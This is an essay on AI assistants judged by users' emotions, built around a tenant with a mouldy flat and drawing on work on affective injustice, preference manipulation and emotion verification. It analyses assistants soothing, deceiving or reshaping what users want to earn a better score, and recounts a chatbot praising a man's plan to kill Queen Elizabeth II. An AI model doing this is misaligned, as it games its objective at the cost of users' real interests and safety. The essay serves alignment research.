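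This is a serious objection to leaving all distress alone, but it doesn't justify silencing every alarm. Suppose that 5 out of 100 alarms are real, that responding to any alarm does 1 unit of harm, and that ignoring a real one does 100. Responding to all of them does 100 units of harm, while silencing all of them does 500. If somebody can check each alarm at a harm of 0.1 units and respond only to the real ones, the checks add 10 units and the responses add 5, for a total of 15. The numbers are invented and assume that the checks are always right, but an easy and fairly reliable check will usually do less harm than either of the other policies.

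An AI assistant can be good at such checks, but scoring it on distress gives it no reason to make them. If the tenant is frightened by a dark patch on the wall, the assistant can ask whether it spreads, whether it smells and whether the child's cough improves away from home. If the patch turns out to be old paint, the assistant can reassure her completely.

### Distress that prevents action

Severe distress can also prevent the action it ought to prompt. A political scientist interviewed in IGCC's *Sad Citizens* began studying depression to find out why poor Americans take less part in politics than rich ones. Poverty is a major risk factor for depression, and he came to think that depression demobilises people. Someone who can barely get out of bed won't attend a council meeting about her rent, even if she has good reason to complain.

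The election studies don't contradict this. Their participants were upset about the news but well enough to fill in surveys, and within that range the more upset people planned to do more. With more severe distress, the relationship may reverse. In the distress model, suppose the tenant calls the inspector only when her distress is between 7 and 12, because below that range she doesn't bother and above it she can't face it. If her distress is 16, halving her sensitivity lowers it to 8 and she calls. If it starts at 8, the same exercise lowers it to 4 and she puts the call off.

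Calming can therefore help someone to act or keep her from acting, and an observer who sees only the fall in distress can't tell which. Reappraisal also doesn't always work. Ford and Troy (2019) stress that the outcome depends on the person's skill and on how intense the stress is. People in the most trouble may well find it hardest to use, and may need medication, a good night's sleep or somebody to ring the inspector for them.

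Treatment can help such people even when it doesn't change their circumstances. Bloom mentions a recent trial in which a therapy chatbot called Therabot improved the symptoms of people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders more than no treatment did. A person who recovers from depression can usually do more about her other problems too. If distress is a useful signal, that is a reason to treat her, because the depression was keeping her from responding to anything.

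### Whose purposes distress serves

Even an accurate and bearable signal may not serve the person who feels it. Natural selection favours traits that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those traits make them happy or good, so an emotion's past usefulness is a poor reason to keep it. Loneliness may have evolved because outcasts left fewer descendants, as Bloom suggests, but a contented hermit who wants no children may reasonably not care about that. Jealousy may have helped some of our ancestors keep their partners, and it still leads people to read their partners' messages.

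Calming people also sometimes improves what they do. Ford and colleagues cite an experiment in which reappraisal led American conservatives to support gay rights more, including same-sex marriage, and they note that reappraisal can help where anger might turn into violence. People who believe that disgust at gay couples is a useful warning will regret the experiment's result, while others will think the warning was false and that gay people are better off when others feel less of that disgust.

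A defender of distress therefore has to say what a particular emotion is good for now, and for whom. This is easy in the tenant's case. She fears for her child's lungs, the danger is real, ringing the inspector would reduce it, and a healthy child is something she wants as well as something natural selection favours. It's harder in the case of a man whose boss has insulted him and who can't afford to resign, because his anger may only spoil his evenings. Some philosophers think that talking him out of justified anger would still wrong him, whatever the effects, but that is a different objection from saying that his anger is useful.

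Distress also stops being useful once a person has done what they can for now. After the inspector has booked a visit and the tenant has moved the child's bed to the dry room, another night of worry won't dry the wall any sooner. The assistant can help her get to sleep, as long as she still keeps the appointment.

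## Which negative emotions are undue

The assistant's goal relies on a definition under which an act is wrong if it causes *undue* negative emotion. The word "undue" might save the goal, since an AI that respected it would perhaps leave the tenant's fear of the mould alone and relieve only distress that she shouldn't have. Distress might count as undue if it is based on a factual mistake, if it does more harm than good, or if the person wouldn't endorse having it. Each reading would rule out some kinds of soothing, but none would reliably lead the AI to get her wall repaired.

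### Distress that doesn't fit the facts

An emotion *fits* when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when there is danger. Philosophers also call such an emotion *apt*. Fit is one of the four standards by which Curry and Cercas Curry judge emotions, and all four could come up in the damp flat:

- The tenant's fear is *wrong about its object* if the dark patch on the wall is old paint.
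- Her fear is *badly grounded* if the patch really is harmful mould, but she fears it only because a fortune-teller told her the flat was cursed.
- Her anger is *imprudent* if it makes her shout at the one housing officer who could help, however badly the landlord has behaved.
- Her envy is *morally objectionable* if the good health of a neighbour's child strikes her as a bad thing.

An emotion can fail several of these tests. Curry and Cercas Curry give the example of hydrophobia, a fear of water that is both unfitting and unreasonable because water is seldom dangerous. An emotion can also pass one test and fail another. Stockdale (2024) points out in *(Why) Do We Need a Theory of Affective Injustice?* that despair about getting a highly competitive job may fit the odds, though hope would serve the applicant better.

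If "undue" means unfitting, only part of the tenant's distress was undue. When alarming stories raised it from 6 to 9, six points fitted the condition of the flat and three came from her mistake. An AI that minimises unfitting distress has a reason to correct the mistake, but no reason to lower her distress below 6, either by telling her that the mould is harmless or by calming her down completely.

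Repairing the wall wouldn't raise the AI's score either. Once the tenant sees the flat accurately, all her remaining distress is fitting, so the AI has a perfect score even though the wall is still wet. This reading of "undue" is even worse as a definition of wrongdoing. The landlord's neglect causes fear that is fitting, and therefore not undue, so by this definition he has done nothing wrong. Nor has a kidnapper whose victims are rightly terrified, but someone whose ghost story leaves listeners unduly afraid has.

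A defender will answer that "undue" was supposed to describe fear that nobody should have *caused*, not fear that the victim shouldn't *feel*. The two do differ, since the tenant is right to feel afraid even though the landlord shouldn't have caused her fear. But we can't determine which fears people shouldn't cause by asking whether the fear fits the situation. We need to know how landlords and kidnappers ought to behave.

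Judging emotions by whether they fit also protects anger better than disappointment when an AI changes what someone wants. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) contrasts the two emotions. If I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I wish you hadn't done it, but if I am angry, my anger implies that you *shouldn't* have. Suppose the AI gets the tenant to stop wanting a dry flat. Any remaining disappointment no longer fits, because she has what she now wants, so under this standard the AI may remove it. Her anger would still fit, because the landlord still owes her a dry flat.

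An objective that targets only unfitting distress also doesn't limit how an AI may reduce that distress. If a man is terrified of a harmless old dog, the AI could falsely tell him that the dog has no teeth. The lie would remove a fear he has no reason to feel, and the objective would not rule it out.

### Anger that fits but makes things worse

A more practical designer might call distress undue when it does more harm than good. This explains why the tenant's fear is worth having until she has rung the inspector, but not at three the next morning. This test also rules out calming her, deceiving her or changing her wishes whenever that would leave the child breathing mould, but permits all three when her distress is useless.

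Whether distress is useful often depends on other people. A tenant's anger may do some good if her landlord responds to complaints. If he is stubborn enough to ignore every complaint, he makes her anger undue, because it only spoils her evenings, and an AI should then get rid of it.

Srinivasan's main example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union. The writer James Baldwin argued that the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans, and spoke of unpaid labour, rape and murder. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr., agreed that the situation was terrible but asked what anyone proposed to do about it, and warned that black anger would meet white violence. Srinivasan calls this kind of reply the *counterproductivity critique*. Its supporters, from the Stoics onward, hold that people shouldn't get angry when anger will only make matters worse.

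Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that anger usually does make matters worse, because she is interested in anger that is both counterproductive and apt. To be apt, anger must be about a real moral violation. The angry person must also know of the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. If a guest lied about enjoying your cooking, you have something to be angry about, but lifelong fury would be out of proportion. Srinivasan adds that people can be aptly angry without always getting their anger exactly right, just as they can know things without being perfect reasoners.

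None of these conditions concerns the emotion's results. In one of her examples, an unfaithful lover warns his partner that her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but he has given her a second reason to be angry, because he is treating her anger as a practical problem and ignoring what he did to cause it. A landlord does something similar when he tells an angry tenant that he deals with polite tenants first.

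Srinivasan thinks apt anger can be valuable even when it does no good. She compares it to the appreciation of beauty, which has a value beyond that of knowing that something is beautiful. She imagines a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything she should, but feels nothing when she sees injustice. Srinivasan thinks something is missing in this person. People who express anger also mark a wrong publicly and call on others to recognise it. A victim who gives up her anger to improve her situation may be choosing well, but she is still sacrificing something of value.

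A sceptic can reply that feelings matter only for what they lead people to do. Srinivasan answers that the same argument would count against valuing beauty, or even knowledge, for its own sake. This makes the sceptic's position harder to accept, but it won't persuade a reader who thinks the cool, decent person lacks nothing.

She argues that anyone who tells victims to drop apt anger because it backfires must explain why the consequences should outweigh the aptness of the anger. She also argues that having to choose between justified anger and a better life is itself an injustice, on top of the one that provoked the anger. She calls this *affective injustice* and compares it to a tax on the minds of people who already have more than their share of troubles. She doesn't conclude that victims should always stay angry. People who urge a victim to hold on to her anger may be using her for a cause,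 and the parent of a black girl who faces sexual harassment at school has no easy advice to give.

Stockdale doubts that having to choose between apt and prudent emotions is itself unjust, because people constantly face that choice. Someone may aptly envy a friend's talent for sport and still do better to get over the envy for the sake of the friendship, and nobody has treated him unjustly. Her objection works against Srinivasan's broad claim, but Srinivasan also considers a narrower claim that the injustice arises only if anger backfires *because* other people respond to it unjustly, for example by dismissing a woman as shrill. On that version, the injustice to the tenant lies in the landlord's habit of punishing tenants who complain, so an AI that takes his habit as given and works on her anger is trying to change the wrong person.

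The assistant might suggest that the tenant feel as angry as she likes but not show it. Srinivasan thinks that, for many people, this is close to being told not to be angry, because raising their voice is part of their anger, as stinging sentences were part of Baldwin's. She makes an exception for violence, which she considers wrong in itself. Srinivasan's argument is more convincing for a shouting match than for an email, since the tenant can be furious while the assistant helps her write a firm, polite complaint that still says the landlord has wronged her.

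### Nussbaum's case against anger

In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), as Srinivasan reports, Martha Nussbaum argues that ordinary anger is never apt, even when the offence is real, because it involves a wish to see the offender suffer. The angry person either believes that this suffering would undo the harm, which is false, or wants to lower the offender's standing relative to her own, which is morally suspect. Nussbaum adds that anger drives away potential allies and inflames conflicts, and she recommends a spirit of civic love in politics instead. Her one exception is *Transition-Anger*, in which a person recognizes that something is outrageous and focuses on preventing it from happening again, without wanting revenge.

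This is the best-developed opposing view, but it doesn't support an AI that only soothes the tenant. Nussbaum would have the tenant give up any hope that the landlord's own roof falls in but keep pressing for repairs, since asking for a dry wall isn't a form of revenge.

Srinivasan replies that anger often involves no wish for revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to recognise the pain the betrayal caused. Recognising it will probably hurt the friend, but the angry person wouldn't be satisfied if her friend suffered in some other way, such as by breaking a leg. If this kind of anger is as common as Srinivasan suspects, Nussbaum's argument applies only to vengeful anger.

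Roux (2025) goes further and calls Transition-Anger a paradigm case of affective injustice, because Nussbaum wants people to move on to it as quickly as they can. This criticism is fair insofar as Nussbaum objects to anger because it damages a victim's cause, since she is then asking victims to give up an apt emotion for the sake of results. It is less fair to her argument about revenge, in which she denies that the anger was apt.

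### What it costs to let go of justified anger

Victims who decide to give up their anger still need a way to do it. Archer and Mills examine the methods psychologists have studied and find a drawback in each.

A British Pakistani can avoid racist colleagues and live where many other British Pakistanis do. He will hear fewer insults, but he will also take less part in the society around him and have fewer chances to change anyone's mind. Others may then blame him for failing to assimilate. A woman whose colleagues tell sexist jokes can stop listening and think about something else, but she may not learn which of them she should never be alone with.

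Reappraisal takes several forms. A woman harassed by a colleague might calm down by deciding that it wasn't really harassment, but she would be mistaken. A footballer who hears racist abuse can remind himself that most of the supporters aren't joining in. That is true, but Archer and Mills think it comes close to ignoring the problem. Taking a broader view can also make people angrier, as when a woman connects one incident of harassment with all the others in her life. If she instead tries to see the incident as an outsider would, she can still judge that the man acted wrongly, but it becomes harder to tell him "you wronged me", which has a force that an outsider's complaint lacks.

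She might also feel the anger and hide it. Archer and Mills cite research that links this habit to heart disease and poorer memory. In one experiment, people who hid their reactions to pictures of injured men did worse on a later memory test than people who reappraised. People who hide their anger may also vent it on other things or people. The writer Soraya Chemaly remembers her mother standing on a veranda and throwing one china plate after another into the air. Audre Lorde wrote that she often took out her anger at racism on other Black women, who hadn't caused it.

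Archer and Mills conclude that victims must either regulate their anger in ways that make the injustice harder to fight or suppress it and harm themselves. These aren't quite the only options. Besides suppression, response modulation includes exercise and slow breathing, which Archer and Mills leave largely unexamined. Somebody who goes for a run after an insult neither denies the insult nor suppresses their anger. Archer and Mills also see no harm in counting to ten before answering. For an AI that targets emotions, the most worrying methods are distraction and reappraisal, because they would be the easiest to use in a text conversation and tend to turn people's attention away from the injustice.

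Victims who stay calm may still not get a hearing. In 2016, the American football player Colin Kaepernick knelt quietly during the national anthem to protest against police racism, and people still demanded that his team fire him. Archer and Mills would prefer that people who react badly to justified anger regulate their own emotions. They compare the situation to a family in which everyone takes care not to set off one volatile relative, although he is the one who ought to control his temper.

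The tenant's assistant can't influence the landlord's temper, because only the tenant is talking to it. But landlords use assistants too, and one helping this landlord draft a furious reply to her complaint could calm him down and then suggest that he send a builder.

### Distress that a person wouldn't endorse

Archer and Mills think it is often fine for people to regulate apt anger for their own sake, and that the injustice comes from others asking them to. That suggests letting the person who feels the distress decide, and counting it as undue if she wouldn't endorse having it. A widower who wants to grieve could then keep his grief, and a nervous flyer who wants to lose her fear could get help.

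Under this reading, an AI may not calm people against their will. The reading also rules out most deception, because hardly any mother would endorse losing her fear through a lie about her child's lungs. But like Bruckner's test, it fails if an AI changes what people endorse along with what they want. The test therefore has to use the wishes a person had before the AI began to influence them, and a long-term AI companion may have been influencing them for years.

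It also gives the wrong answer about guilt. A thief who would rather not feel guilty doesn't endorse his guilt, so the AI would be allowed to remove it. People with weak consciences would generally have a stronger claim to this relief than people who think they should feel guilty.

People can also make the opposite mistake and endorse distress they would be better off without. Stockdale describes *internalised oppression*, in which people absorb a society's low opinion of their group and come to feel ashamed of who they are. A woman in this position may think she deserves her shame, and an AI that relied on her endorsement would leave it in place. If she has also learned that women shouldn't get angry, she may ask the AI to remove anger that is apt.

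Part of the trouble may be that "undue" has to cover two different things. In Stockdale's summary, Gallegos (2021) treats subjective well-being and emotional aptness as separate goods, and suggests that people may suffer an injustice when others deprive them of either. Relieving a victim's anger can improve her well-being while making her emotions less apt. People don't object to relieving an unfounded fear because doing so improves both.

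### Machines that can't tell what anger is about

On any of these readings, an AI has to separate due distress from undue distress, and measuring the distress more accurately won't help it do so. In *AI Emotion Recognition and Affective Injustice*, Dale and Gubka discuss software that infers emotions from facial expressions, which organisations use to help assess job applicants, estimate whether someone might commit a crime, and check whether students are paying attention online. They argue that even if the software recognised every emotion reliably, it couldn't assess whether an emotion was apt, and that this matters for how we ought to treat the person. For example, one job applicant may scowl because the interviewer asked whether she plans to have children, while another may scowl at a fair question. The software would infer the same emotion from both faces.

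Their objection is strongest against software that analyzes only a person's face. An assistant that has read the tenant's lease and emails has more evidence, but it also needs a view about what landlords owe their tenants.

Software may misjudge how people ought to feel, as well as what they have to be upset about. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) warns of "emotional imperialism", in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treats that group's own norms as inferior. For example, an AI that learned from one group what proper anger looks like might judge that people in another group have lost control when they are arguing as they normally do.

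Monrad (2024) asked ChatGPT what makes anger appropriate or inappropriate, and when and how people should express it. The answers didn't forbid anger, but they favoured calm, private talk and discouraged aggression. Nearly all described the intensity of anger as a problem that could make people ill, damage relationships or interfere with work. The answers were much more detailed when she asked how to manage anger. They recommended deep breathing, humour, positive self-talk, exercise, meditation, music, talking to a friend, and therapy.

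The chatbot advised people who were angry at work to be constructive, avoid venting to colleagues and keep their careers in mind. If the anger persisted, it suggested going to the personnel department or a mental health professional. It didn't mention workers' rights, unions or collective protest. Monrad concludes that the advice makes anger private, cools it down, and makes the angry person responsible for finding a solution everyone can live with.

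That last tendency, encouraging people to raise their complaints, is a problem-focused response, so the chatbot did more than soothe them. But it considered only the remedies that one person can pursue politely. The tenant would have learned to breathe deeply and then explain her concerns to a landlord who doesn't answer. A tenants' association might achieve more, particularly if half the building has damp, which she is more likely to discover by venting to her neighbours.

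Monrad studied one chatbot, her questions were mostly general, and the answers are now more than two years old. A current assistant that knows the facts of a case may well suggest an inspector or a union. Monrad also notes that the chatbot picked up these norms from its training data. So they are probably common among people who write online in English, including some who would advise the tenant if she had no chatbot.

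### When changing the feeling is the right help

None of this makes emotion-focused help suspect in general. For a woman who is terrified of house spiders, the fear is the problem. A therapist might have her look at photographs, then sit across the room from a spider in a jar, and eventually let one walk over her hand. This changes her fear without changing her surroundings, and nobody thinks the therapist should have removed the spiders instead. The treatment also teaches her something true, because at each step the disaster she expected doesn't happen.

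Chronic pain that has outlasted the injury is similar. It is no longer a sign of damage that rest could prevent, so it makes sense to learn to pay it less attention and live more fully despite it. But someone has to look for a cause first. Otherwise a disease could go unnoticed, like the toothache hidden by the nursing-home resident's sedative. Many patients with real diseases have been told that their pain was all in their heads.

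Unlike a phobia, grief fits the situation. A man whose wife has died is right to think that he has lost something of great value, and his loss will be just as real in ten years. Most people still hope that his grief will fade, and they don't think he has misjudged her worth when he first enjoys a meal again, so fit can't be all that matters in deciding how long grief should last. Friends who sit with him or take him for a walk change how he feels without changing the loss, and they aren't neglecting a repair, because none is possible. But they shouldn't hurry him to ease their own discomfort with his sadness.

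A patient with an incurable illness may have good reason to despair of a cure and still have much to decide, such as where to spend her last months and whom to see. Calming her can help her make these decisions, but telling her falsely that she will recover would deprive her of the chance to make them. If she prefers not to hear the details, a doctor who respects her wish isn't deceiving her, as long as she can ask at any time.

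The Stoics would extend this kind of help to every trouble. Epictetus, who had been a slave, opens his *Handbook* by dividing things that are up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from things that aren't, such as our bodies, property and reputation. On this view, only the first kind should trouble us. Distress about anything else rests on a false judgement about what is good or bad, so nearly all distress is unfitting. Isaiah Berlin compared this attitude to cutting off a wounded leg, but his objection concerned freedom. Epictetus's advice may still be a good way to live with what we can't change.

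Stoicism still leaves room for changing one's circumstances. A Stoic mother would see protecting her child as part of her role, and would ring the inspector without being frightened. The advice is harder to apply than it looks, because people have to judge what is in their power. A tenant who has sent five unanswered emails may conclude too early that she can't get the damp fixed. Twenty tenants withholding rent together, where the law allows it, could easily force repairs that one tenant may be unable to get alone. Stoicism is also something a person practises on herself, and it is much less attractive when recommended by someone responsible for fixing the problem, such as the landlord.

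### Questions that separate the cases

The table lists, as questions, several ways the acceptable cases differ from the bad ones. The phobia is of harmless spiders, and the call-centre worker has just finished a call with an abusive customer.

| Question | Tenant | Call-centre worker | Bereaved man | Woman with a phobia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the distress fit? | Yes, the mould is harming her child | Yes, although the call is over | Yes | No |
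| Can anyone change the cause? | Yes, the landlord, and an inspector can press him | Partly, since the employer can shorten queues and cut off abusive callers | No | Yes, because the cause is her own fear |
| Did the person choose the help? | She asked for help, but not to stop minding | Partly, since she can postpone a break but her employer chose the software | Yes, if he looked for company | Yes |
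| Can it be undone? | Calming can, but the harm to the child may not be reversible | Yes, it soon wears off | Yes, if nobody has deceived him | Not easily, but she wants it to last |
| Who gains from the calm? | The landlord, and she does for a while | She does, and so does her employer | He does | She does |
| What would be reasonable help? | Repair, with calming if it helps her act | A break now, then changes to the job | Comfort at his own pace | Treating the fear |

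No single row is enough to decide a case. The phobic woman's fear is unfitting, but her husband would still wrong her if he locked her in a shed full of spiders to cure it. The easy answers in the bereaved man's row also depend on the details. Suppose his wife died because a hospital gave her the wrong drug, and the hospital then offers him free counselling. Although her death can't be undone, someone can still change the procedure that led to it, and the hospital benefits if he feels too peaceful to ask questions. The counselling may still help him, and he should be able to accept it and also demand an inquiry.

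The question of who gains is often the easiest of these to investigate. Other people's gain is a useful warning, but it doesn't make help illegitimate. For example, an airline profits when a nervous flyer gets over her fear. The gain becomes a problem when whoever benefits from the calm could also have removed the cause of the distress, as the landlord and the call-centre employer can.

### The knowledge that the definition leaves out

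An AI could ask all of these questions and still be unable to tell whether anger fits, because that depends on whether somebody did wrong. On Srinivasan's account, anger is apt when it responds to a moral violation. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds her persuasive but notes that we need an independent theory of morality to recognise the violation, and her account doesn't provide one.

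Srinivasan can borrow a moral theory from elsewhere. Someone who *defines* wrong by undue emotion can't, because the definition was supposed to be the theory. Suppose that the landlord's neglect causes only one negative emotion, the tenant's anger, and that she meets Srinivasan's other conditions for being aptly angry. If the definition is a complete account of wrong and "undue" means unfitting, then:

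1. The neglect is wrong if, and only if, her anger about it is undue.
2. Her anger is undue if, and only if, it doesn't fit.
3. Her anger doesn't fit if, and only if, the neglect isn't wrong.
4. So the neglect is wrong if, and only if, it isn't wrong.

That is a contradiction. A defender can avoid it by returning to the idea that undue anger is anger nobody should have caused. The definition then means that the neglect is wrong if it causes anger that it was wrong to cause. This is consistent, but people can accept it just as easily whether or not they think the landlord did anything wrong.

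The other two readings avoid the contradiction, but applying them also requires moral knowledge. An AI has to know what counts as harm before it can judge whether distress does more harm than good. If only distress counts, the AI does no harm by permanently calming everyone. If damage to a child's lungs also counts, then wrongness no longer depends on feelings alone. The AI also has to know which influences on a person's wishes were legitimate before it can judge what she would endorse.

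Before the assistant can decide whether the tenant's anger is undue, it has to know what a landlord owes his tenants, and it can't work that out just from how upset everyone in the building is. The lease and the housing code are a reasonable place to start, but where they don't cover the problem or are unjust, the assistant will need moral arguments.

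## Objectives and rules that favour fixing the cause

A designer can try to improve the assistant without first working out everything that landlords owe their tenants. She can change whose wishes count towards its score, limit how it may influence people, or have somebody check the wall.

### Whose preferences count when preferences change

She might begin by scoring the assistant on whether the tenant gets what she wants, rather than on how upset the tenant is. But the assistant can still earn a high score by changing what the tenant wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

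AI researchers usually model a system's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that gives each step a number. The system tries to make the sum of those numbers as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of functions, R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges events. In their *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, the transition rule

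T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action *a* turns a world *s* and a person θ into *s′* and θ′. An action can therefore change the flat, the tenant or both. She may rate the same damp week badly now and think it was fine a month later, and nothing in the mathematics determines which rating to use.

Suppose the tenant rates a week in a damp flat at −6 and a week in a dry one at 0. The assistant can get the damp repaired, which takes four weeks, and the hassle lowers her rating by one more point in each of them. Or it can spend a week persuading her to accept the damp, after which she rates damp and dry weeks alike at 0. With these invented numbers, her ratings over ten weeks add up as follows.

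| Preferences used to judge the ten weeks | Do nothing | Persuade her | Repair the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | −60 | −60 | −28 |
| Her current ones, week by week | −60 | −6 | −28 |
| Her final ones | −60 | 0 | −28 |

Only her initial preferences favour the repair. Persuasion earns nothing by that standard, because every damp week is still bad by the preferences she had when she first wrote to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare the second row to recommender systems that learn from each click as it happens, and the third to standard training on human feedback, in which people judge a reply after it may have influenced them.

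Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences also has drawbacks. Suppose the tenant is determined to stay in the flat, but a long conversation with the assistant about her child's lungs and her sister's spare room convinces her that moving would be better. She has changed her mind for good reasons, but by her initial preferences the assistant has achieved nothing, and helping her move counts against it. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, and it keeps encouraging those habits. In another, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now rates every step at −10.

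Carroll and colleagues examine five other standards, and the tenant's case shows problems with most of them. A system could use the preferences the tenant would have had without the AI. If she would have stopped hoping for a dry flat after three weeks anyway, doing nothing scores −18 and the repair −22, so the system would leave the flat damp. A system that considers only the present week would also avoid the repair, because the repair's first week scores −7 and a week of doing nothing scores −6. A stricter rule forbids the assistant to alter the course of her cognitive state at all. Her beliefs are part of that state, so even telling her that housing inspectors exist would break the rule. The designer could also privilege one standpoint, such as that of a calm and well-informed tenant, but choosing it would require moral judgement.

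The most cautious standard, which the researchers propose themselves, requires every version of the person who could come about to rate the assistant's behaviour at least as highly as having no assistant. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that no other option improves on for some versions without being worse for others. This gives a veto to versions of the person who don't exist yet. A tenant who had accepted the damp would see the repair as four weeks of hassle for nothing and rate it at −4, so the repair fails. Persuasion passes, because both versions of her rate it the same as inaction. The result changes if the contented tenant would like a dry wall even slightly. If she valued it at one point a week, six dry weeks would outweigh four weeks of hassle, and the assistant would be allowed to repair the flat.

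Scoring over a longer period doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system that adds up current preferences will influence her if it plans far enough ahead and her long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it. This would apply to the tenant if the damp came back every winter, however often somebody treated it. Scoring over a very short period is also a problem, because it favours clickbait, which pleases people today and annoys them later.

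All eight standards therefore either allow unwanted influence or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. The examples are tiny and show only that each standard can fail, not how often it would. Initial preferences seem a sensible standard for a short task with a clear goal, such as getting one wall dry, but they are a poor one for a companion that someone talks to for ten years.

### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

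Many people care about how others influence them, as well as about what they end up wanting. The tenant may be happy for a friend to argue her out of a fight with the landlord, but not for an assistant to wear her down over several weeks. Such preferences about how her own preferences may change are called *meta-preferences*. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express them only indirectly.

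*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns them into five constraints on the policies a system may use. Within those constraints, the system still tries to improve a person's well-being, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

| Constraint | What it requires | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her urges, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | Removing her concern for the child's health, which also removes the conflict |
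| Reflective endorsement | She approves when she looks back at the end | Changing the standards she looks back with |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a baseline, such as how they would develop with little intervention | Leaving her resigned to the damp if she was resigned already |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow if they affect what she wants | Leaving alone a comforting mistake that she made herself |
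| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Listing every option without helping her use any |

The constraints are more useful together. If the assistant changed the tenant's standards, she might approve of having accepted the damp, but bounded influence would limit that change. Epistemic integrity is probably the most valuable constraint for her. It concerns what she ends up believing, so it rules out true remarks about winter coughs that leave her thinking the damp is harmless. It also permits the assistant to correct her if alarming stories have made her too frightened.

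Bounded influence is harder to get right. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have in week *t* with the assistant and those she would have under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ in every week, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B over the whole period.

They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far she is from the baseline in any week. If δ is 1, an assistant can never get her from wanting a flat at 10 to accepting one at 4, however slowly it goes. The total *B* also counts a lasting change again every week, so a six-point change uses up a budget of 30 in five weeks, and a one-point change in thirty. That restrains manipulation, but it equally restrains an assistant that helps an injured runner learn to love swimming.

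The choice of baseline matters as much as the numbers. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The same problem arises with the tenant's neighbour, who grew up in damp rooms and expects nothing better, because limiting how far an assistant may change her preferences also preserves her low expectations.

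Kanwal and Tran offer a conceptual sketch that they haven't tested, and they leave open how to measure the distances and where to set the limits. Their constraints mostly forbid actions, so an assistant that did nothing about the mould would break few of them. Its reason to repair the mould would have to come from the estimate of well-being. The framework is useful here because it represents the world, the person's beliefs about the world and her preferences as three separate variables, so a designer can at least record that the wall is wet, whatever she believes or prefers.

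### Checking replies against rules about emotion

Another approach is to check each reply for its effect on the user's emotions. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) presents a formal language for this, developed at Umeå University. A programmer specifies which changes in mental state a reply must not cause, and a logic program finds the sequences of actions that obey those rules.

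The researchers describe an emotion by four judgements, which they take from the psychologist Ira Roseman: how important the matter is to the person, how attainable her goal is, who or what is responsible, and how much control she has. Responsibility has four possible values and the other judgements have three each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 emotional states, sixteen of them named. Someone who is angry, for instance, sees an important goal as out of reach, holds another person responsible and feels able to act.

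Brännström and Nieves compare two sets of rules. *Hedonic* rules aim to increase pleasant emotion and reduce unpleasant emotion. In the formal version, importance may never exceed attainability. *Utilitarian* rules allow unpleasant emotion if it helps a person deal with her situation. They require her to see the matter as important and herself as able to control it.

The tenant's anger breaks the hedonic rule, because a dry flat matters a lot to her and seems unattainable. An assistant can satisfy the rule by making the repair more likely or by making it matter less to her. The computer-generated plans show the second approach. One of them takes a person from anger at somebody to liking them in six steps. It first lowers the angry person's sense of control, then the importance of the matter, and the goal seems attainable only at the fifth step. Applied to the tenant, this plan would make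 her feel helpless, then indifferent, and finally fond of her landlord.

The utilitarian rules would keep the repair important to the tenant, but they also have a serious flaw. They require her to hold herself or the environment responsible, never another person. Under these rules, the plan for turning anger into frustration starts by shifting the blame from the other person to the environment. The tenant would stay determined to get the wall dry but would stop thinking the landlord had wronged her. If her anger is apt, that is a loss, and she may also lose a legal claim as a result.

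The paper's worked dialogue comes from the criminal case of a man who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot before he set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court sentenced him to nine years. In the excerpt, he tells the chatbot that he believes killing her is his purpose, and it praises this as wise. When he asks why, it mentions his training, and when he wonders whether he can succeed at Windsor, it assures him that he can. Brännström and Nieves estimate that these exchanges take him from anger through guilt, pride and hope to joy. All three of the chatbot's replies satisfy the hedonic principle but violate the utilitarian one.

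This vividly shows that a system can improve someone's mood at every turn while encouraging a murder. It is a less convincing case for the utilitarian rules, which contain nothing about murder either. The replies broke those rules because they left the man with the wrong levels of importance and control. A chatbot would have satisfied the utilitarian principle by telling him that the killing was vital, that it was his own responsibility and that he was fully able to do it.

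The method also needs more work before anybody relies on it. The researchers assigned the emotional effect of each message themselves, and they haven't yet tried the system with users. Several rules in the program reverse those in the formal definition, which could change a verdict. Checking replies might still catch an assistant that keeps lowering the importance of a user's complaint. The language can also represent facts about the environment, but the dialogue leaves them out, so the check covers only what happens in the user's mind.

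### Measuring the wall as well as the mood

A more direct repair is to record the condition of the flat separately from the tenant's mood and give the assistant credit for improving it. In the cost model, removing her distress had a difficulty of 18 by repair and 3 by reassurance. Suppose the assistant also earns *w* for every point by which the true state of the flat improves. Repair improves it by six points and reassurance by none, so repair scores better when

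6w − 18 > −3, or w > 2.5.

This works even if the assistant could change what she wants, because a moisture meter gives the same reading whether or not she minds.

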